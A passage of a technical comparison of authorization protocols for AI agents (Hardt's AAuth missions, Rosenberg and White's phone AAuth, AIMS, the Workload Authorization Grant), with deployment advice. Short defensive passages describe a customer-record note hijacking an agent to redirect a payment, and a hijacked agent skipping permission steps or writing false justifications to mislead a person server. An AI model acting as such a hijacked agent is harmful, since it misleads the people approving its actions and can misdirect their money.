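Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and now works at the identity company Hellō. He objects that an OAuth client has no identity of its own, since GitHub doesn't recognize a `client_id` issued by Google. An API key has to be copied to wherever the software runs, and he expects someone will eventually copy it somewhere else. SPIFFE and WIMSE avoid shared secrets, but in his view they don't help an agent that works across companies.

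He therefore gives each agent a signing key and an identifier such as `aauth:sales-assistant@employer.example`. Hardt defines six parties:

| Party | Function | In Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Answers for what the agent does | Ana, or her employer |
| Agent | Signs every request | The assistant |
| Agent provider | Issues the agent's identity | A server at the employer |
| Person server | Obtains consent, confirms who the person is, and keeps records | A server that the person chooses |
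| Resource | Holds the data or function | The CRM server; the billing service |
| Access server (optional) | Applies the resource's rules and issues tokens | A server at the billing company |

Three kinds of token pass between them. The agent provider issues an agent token, which ties the identifier to the key and should last at most 24 hours. The resource issues a resource token, which describes the access the agent needs and should last at most five minutes. The person server or access server then issues an auth token, which grants the access for up to an hour. None of these tokens works without the agent's key. There is no refresh token, so the agent has to return to the resource for each renewal, and the resource can set stricter terms each time.

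At first contact, the assistant signs its request and attaches the agent token. The billing service fetches the agent provider's public keys from the employer's domain and checks both signatures. It needs no earlier record of the assistant. It can then use any of four access modes:

| Mode | How the service decides |
|---|---|
| Identity-based | It accepts or refuses the agent by its identity alone, as it might with an API key |
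| Resource-managed | It sends the user to its own login or approval page |
| Asserted by the person server | The person server confirms the user's identity and consent, and the service applies its own rules |
| Federated | The person server forwards the request to the service's access server, which issues the token |

A company can add AAuth without dropping OAuth. In AAuth's resource-managed mode, a service can wrap the token from its existing OAuth system so that the token works only with the agent's signature.

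The signatures in the draft's sample requests cover the method, host and path but not the body. The billing service should add `content-digest` to its list of required signature components to protect the invoice amount.

### Missions

An agent with a person server can also propose a mission, a plain-language description of what it intends to do. Ana can question the assistant about the proposal or change it. After she approves, the person server returns the final version, which might look like this:

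```
{
  "approver": "https://person.employer.example",
  "agent": "aauth:sales-assistant@employer.example",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "description": "Read Northwind's record and create one
                  invoice for September, for at most $500."
}
```

A SHA-256 hash of this text identifies the mission in later requests, so nobody can change the text afterwards. Services receive the hash and the person server's address but not the text itself, so the billing company doesn't learn what else Ana asked for. The person server logs each request and compares it with the mission. When the assistant reports that it has finished, Ana closes the mission or asks further questions.

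Missions have two practical weaknesses. For actions that involve no outside service, such as writing a file, the person server depends on the agent to ask permission and report the result. A hijacked agent could skip both steps. Hardt also leaves the procedure for revoking a mission early to a later document.

### Rosenberg and White's AAuth: agents on the phone

Rosenberg works at Five9, which sells call center software, and White works at Bitwave. They consider a customer who phones a company and talks to an AI agent. The caller can't open an OAuth approval page over a phone line. Older phone bots used a service account with access to every customer's data and passed the caller's account number with each request. If a language model supplies the wrong number, one patient's prescription could be sent to another. Rosenberg and White want the agent to hold a token that works only for the caller.

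The agent collects several personal details, such as the caller's name, date of birth and last four Social Security digits, and sends them to the authorization server. The server issues a token only if they all match one customer. If the model garbles the date of birth, the combination will probably match nobody. Suppose a company has a million customers and checks only the four digits and the date of birth, with birth dates spread over 80 years:

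`10,000 × 29,200 = 292 million combinations`

A random combination would then match some customer about once in 292 attempts, and requiring a name as well would make accidental matches much rarer. These checks protect against a model that gets the details wrong, but not against a thief who knows Ana's details. Lombardo (2025) objected in *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00* that such details identify people without authenticating them, and that they leak constantly. He suggested CIBA instead. CIBA is safer for callers who have the company's app, but it excludes those who don't.

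For riskier actions, a human support worker approves the request, and the agent waits for the token. The earlier *AAuth* (White, 2025) proposed that the agent similarly wait for the end user's approval. The later draft doesn't address unknown servers, since its sample request uses a client identifier and secret that the agent must already have. It also doesn't fully define the messages for submitting personal details.

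### Ana's task under AIMS and Hardt's AAuth

The CRM lookup is nearly the same in both because Ana's employer runs all the servers. The table assumes that the assistant has never dealt with the billing company and that, under AAuth, the billing service relies on the person server.

| Stage | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The employer issues a workload identity and publishes the assistant's client description | The employer issues an agent token; Ana approves a mission |
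| CRM lookup | The employer's authorization server issues an access token | The employer's person server issues an auth token |
| First call to the billing service | The service returns a 401 that points to its metadata | The service returns a 401 that contains a resource token |
| Finding the right server | The assistant fetches two metadata documents | The assistant already knows its person server |
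| Permission | Ana approves on the billing company's page, and the assistant exchanges a code for a token | The person server checks the mission, asks Ana if necessary, and issues a token |
| Invoice | The assistant sends the access token | The assistant signs the request and attaches the auth token |

AAuth needs fewer requests than AIMS for the billing half, but the difference is too small to matter. Under AIMS, the assistant sends five requests, plus a step in Ana's browser. Under AAuth, it sends three, plus some polling if the person server has to wait for Ana.

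The work each company must do matters more. Under AIMS, the billing company needs an authorization server that accepts metadata documents, which it can already buy. Under AAuth, the billing company has to check signatures, issue resource tokens and decide how far to trust other people's person servers. Ana's employer also has to run two new kinds of server.

With OAuth, Ana approves access on a page that the billing company controls. AAuth lets her approve one mission covering several services, which means fewer prompts, but the billing company then relies on an outside server for her consent. In Hardt's design, services treat the same user identifier from two person servers as two different people, so a stranger's person server can't open Ana's account by copying her identifier. It might be able to if the service matched accounts by email address.

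Neither approach alone stops a note in a customer record from redirecting the payment. Detailed OAuth permissions can at least limit the assistant to the amount and bank account that Ana approved. In the basic AAuth flow, the resource token contains only a scope, such as `invoices.create`. The assistant explains the details in its own words, so a hijacked assistant could falsify them. Hardt allows later specifications to replace scopes with something more precise. For now, the billing company should ask Ana directly to confirm large invoices.

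### Whether a client needs an identity of its own

Hardt's criticism of the `client_id` applies well to DCR but less well to client ID metadata documents, which work at any server that supports them. His protocol still adds an identity for each running copy, a signature on every request, and access without an authorization server, which would help small services that now hand out API keys.

Recent deployments show demand for such identities. According to Lombardo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake all let workloads authenticate to their platforms without static API keys. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. An administrator configures a service's authorization server once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a grant for each agent, and the server doesn't reject an agent for being new. Carleton works at Anthropic,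 and the current version's co-authors include Campbell, Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki. In December, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* that Anthropic had added beta support for the grant.

This is good evidence that OAuth can give individual agents their own identities. It is weak evidence that OAuth can do this between two companies with no previous relationship, because an administrator has to set up the trust first. The grant also covers only agents that act for themselves, so the billing company could not tell from it that Ana had asked for the invoice.

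An identity that works everywhere reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they act for. Hardt recommends giving each service a different identifier for Ana so that services can't compare their records of her. But the agent's identifier normally stays the same. If Ana had a personal agent that served nobody else, two services could recognise her by its identifier, whereas a `client_id` shared by thousands of users reveals much less.

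### Whether scopes can express intent

Under AIMS, the agent turns its mission into specific permissions before it asks for access. Hardt keeps the original description of the mission because he thinks some decisions can't be reduced to rules written in advance.

Hardt's best example is a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor to charge a card. The traveler never had permission to operate the processor, so the purchase would be blocked if each step could only narrow the permissions from the previous one. Hardt therefore lets a later service receive permissions that the earlier one lacked, and relies on the person server to refuse requests outside the mission.

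This flexibility removes a firm limit, because the "$500" in Ana's mission is part of a sentence that the billing service never sees. Hardt allows the decision-maker to be an AI, and the assistant's written justification might mislead it. He requires person servers to sanitize that text before displaying it, which blocks malicious scripts but not false statements. There appear to be no published measurements of how often a person server would approve requests outside a mission. Until there are, limits on money and data belong in permissions that a service can enforce, with the mission as an additional check.

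### Whether a new protocol can win adoption

Hardt designed AAuth so that each party can adopt it separately. Services that don't recognise AAuth signatures ignore them, and a person server can control an agent's local tools before any outside service supports the protocol. But an agent still needs an OAuth token or API key for any service that ignores its signatures, so early adopters will have to maintain both systems.

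Existing standards have the advantage in deployment, while the public case for AAuth still rests mainly on its design. Tabata describes the July 2026 authorization changes in the Model Context Protocol as six refinements of OAuth and OpenID Connect, so one of the most widely used agent protocols is still building on existing standards. The OAuth group is also reconsidering whether its assumptions hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan reports a series of meetings on this question in September 2026, with more planned for October.

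OAuth is widely used, but deployed OAuth servers still have security flaws. When a person server handles consent, AAuth doesn't send an authorization code through the browser, which prevents attacks that steal the code there. An attacker can still start a request and send Ana the link to approve it. Hardt's strongest defense is for the person server to contact her directly, for example with a notification on her phone.

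OAuth also has a longer record of formal analysis. In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz built a mathematical model of OAuth 2.0, found several attacks, including the mix-up attack, and proved a corrected version secure within their model. Their proof doesn't cover everything AIMS combines with OAuth. No comparable proof seems to exist for AIMS as a whole or for Hardt's AAuth, which went through two versions in July and August 2026.

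### Where the proposals stand

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and such drafts have no formal standing there. A draft is adopted when a working group agrees to develop it, though the group may still change or abandon it.

| Proposal | Standing in December 2026 | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group; not a finished standard | Defakto, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
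| Hardt's AAuth | Individual draft; also an input to OpenID Foundation work | Hellō |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Individual draft; expired in April 2026 | Five9, Bitwave |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Individual draft, with beta support at Anthropic | Include Anthropic and OpenAI |

Several of these companies sell identity products. Okta and Ping Identity would benefit if agents kept using the kind of authorization server they already offer, and Hellō would benefit from a protocol that its employee designed. Either side could still be right, but these interests make independent tests more valuable than endorsements.

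In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to them. The paper is an early proposal, so companies can't yet treat it as finished guidance. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a NIST blog post co-written with Ryan Galluzzo, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation.

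### What to use now

For an internal service, the existing standards that AIMS combines are the best choice. One company controls both the agents and the service, so it can issue workload identities, register each agent in advance and use OAuth when an agent acts for an employee. AAuth's support for agents the service doesn't already know adds little here.

A company agent that uses outside software should also use OAuth, because most outside services accept it. If the two companies already share single sign-on, the employer can use the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. Otherwise, the agent can publish a metadata document and send each user to the service's approval page. For scheduled work that no particular person requested, the Workload Authorization Grant is worth trying if both sides support it, with ordinary client registration as a fallback.

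A public agent, such as a travel assistant that anyone can install, connects to the most unfamiliar services and could benefit most from AAuth. Its developer should still start with OAuth and a metadata document, then add AAuth signatures for services that check them. A service that issues API keys to such agents could try the identity-based mode first, on data that would do little harm if it leaked. If people call the agent by phone, it should send them an approval request through an app or a secure link, and transfer the call to a human when they can't use either.
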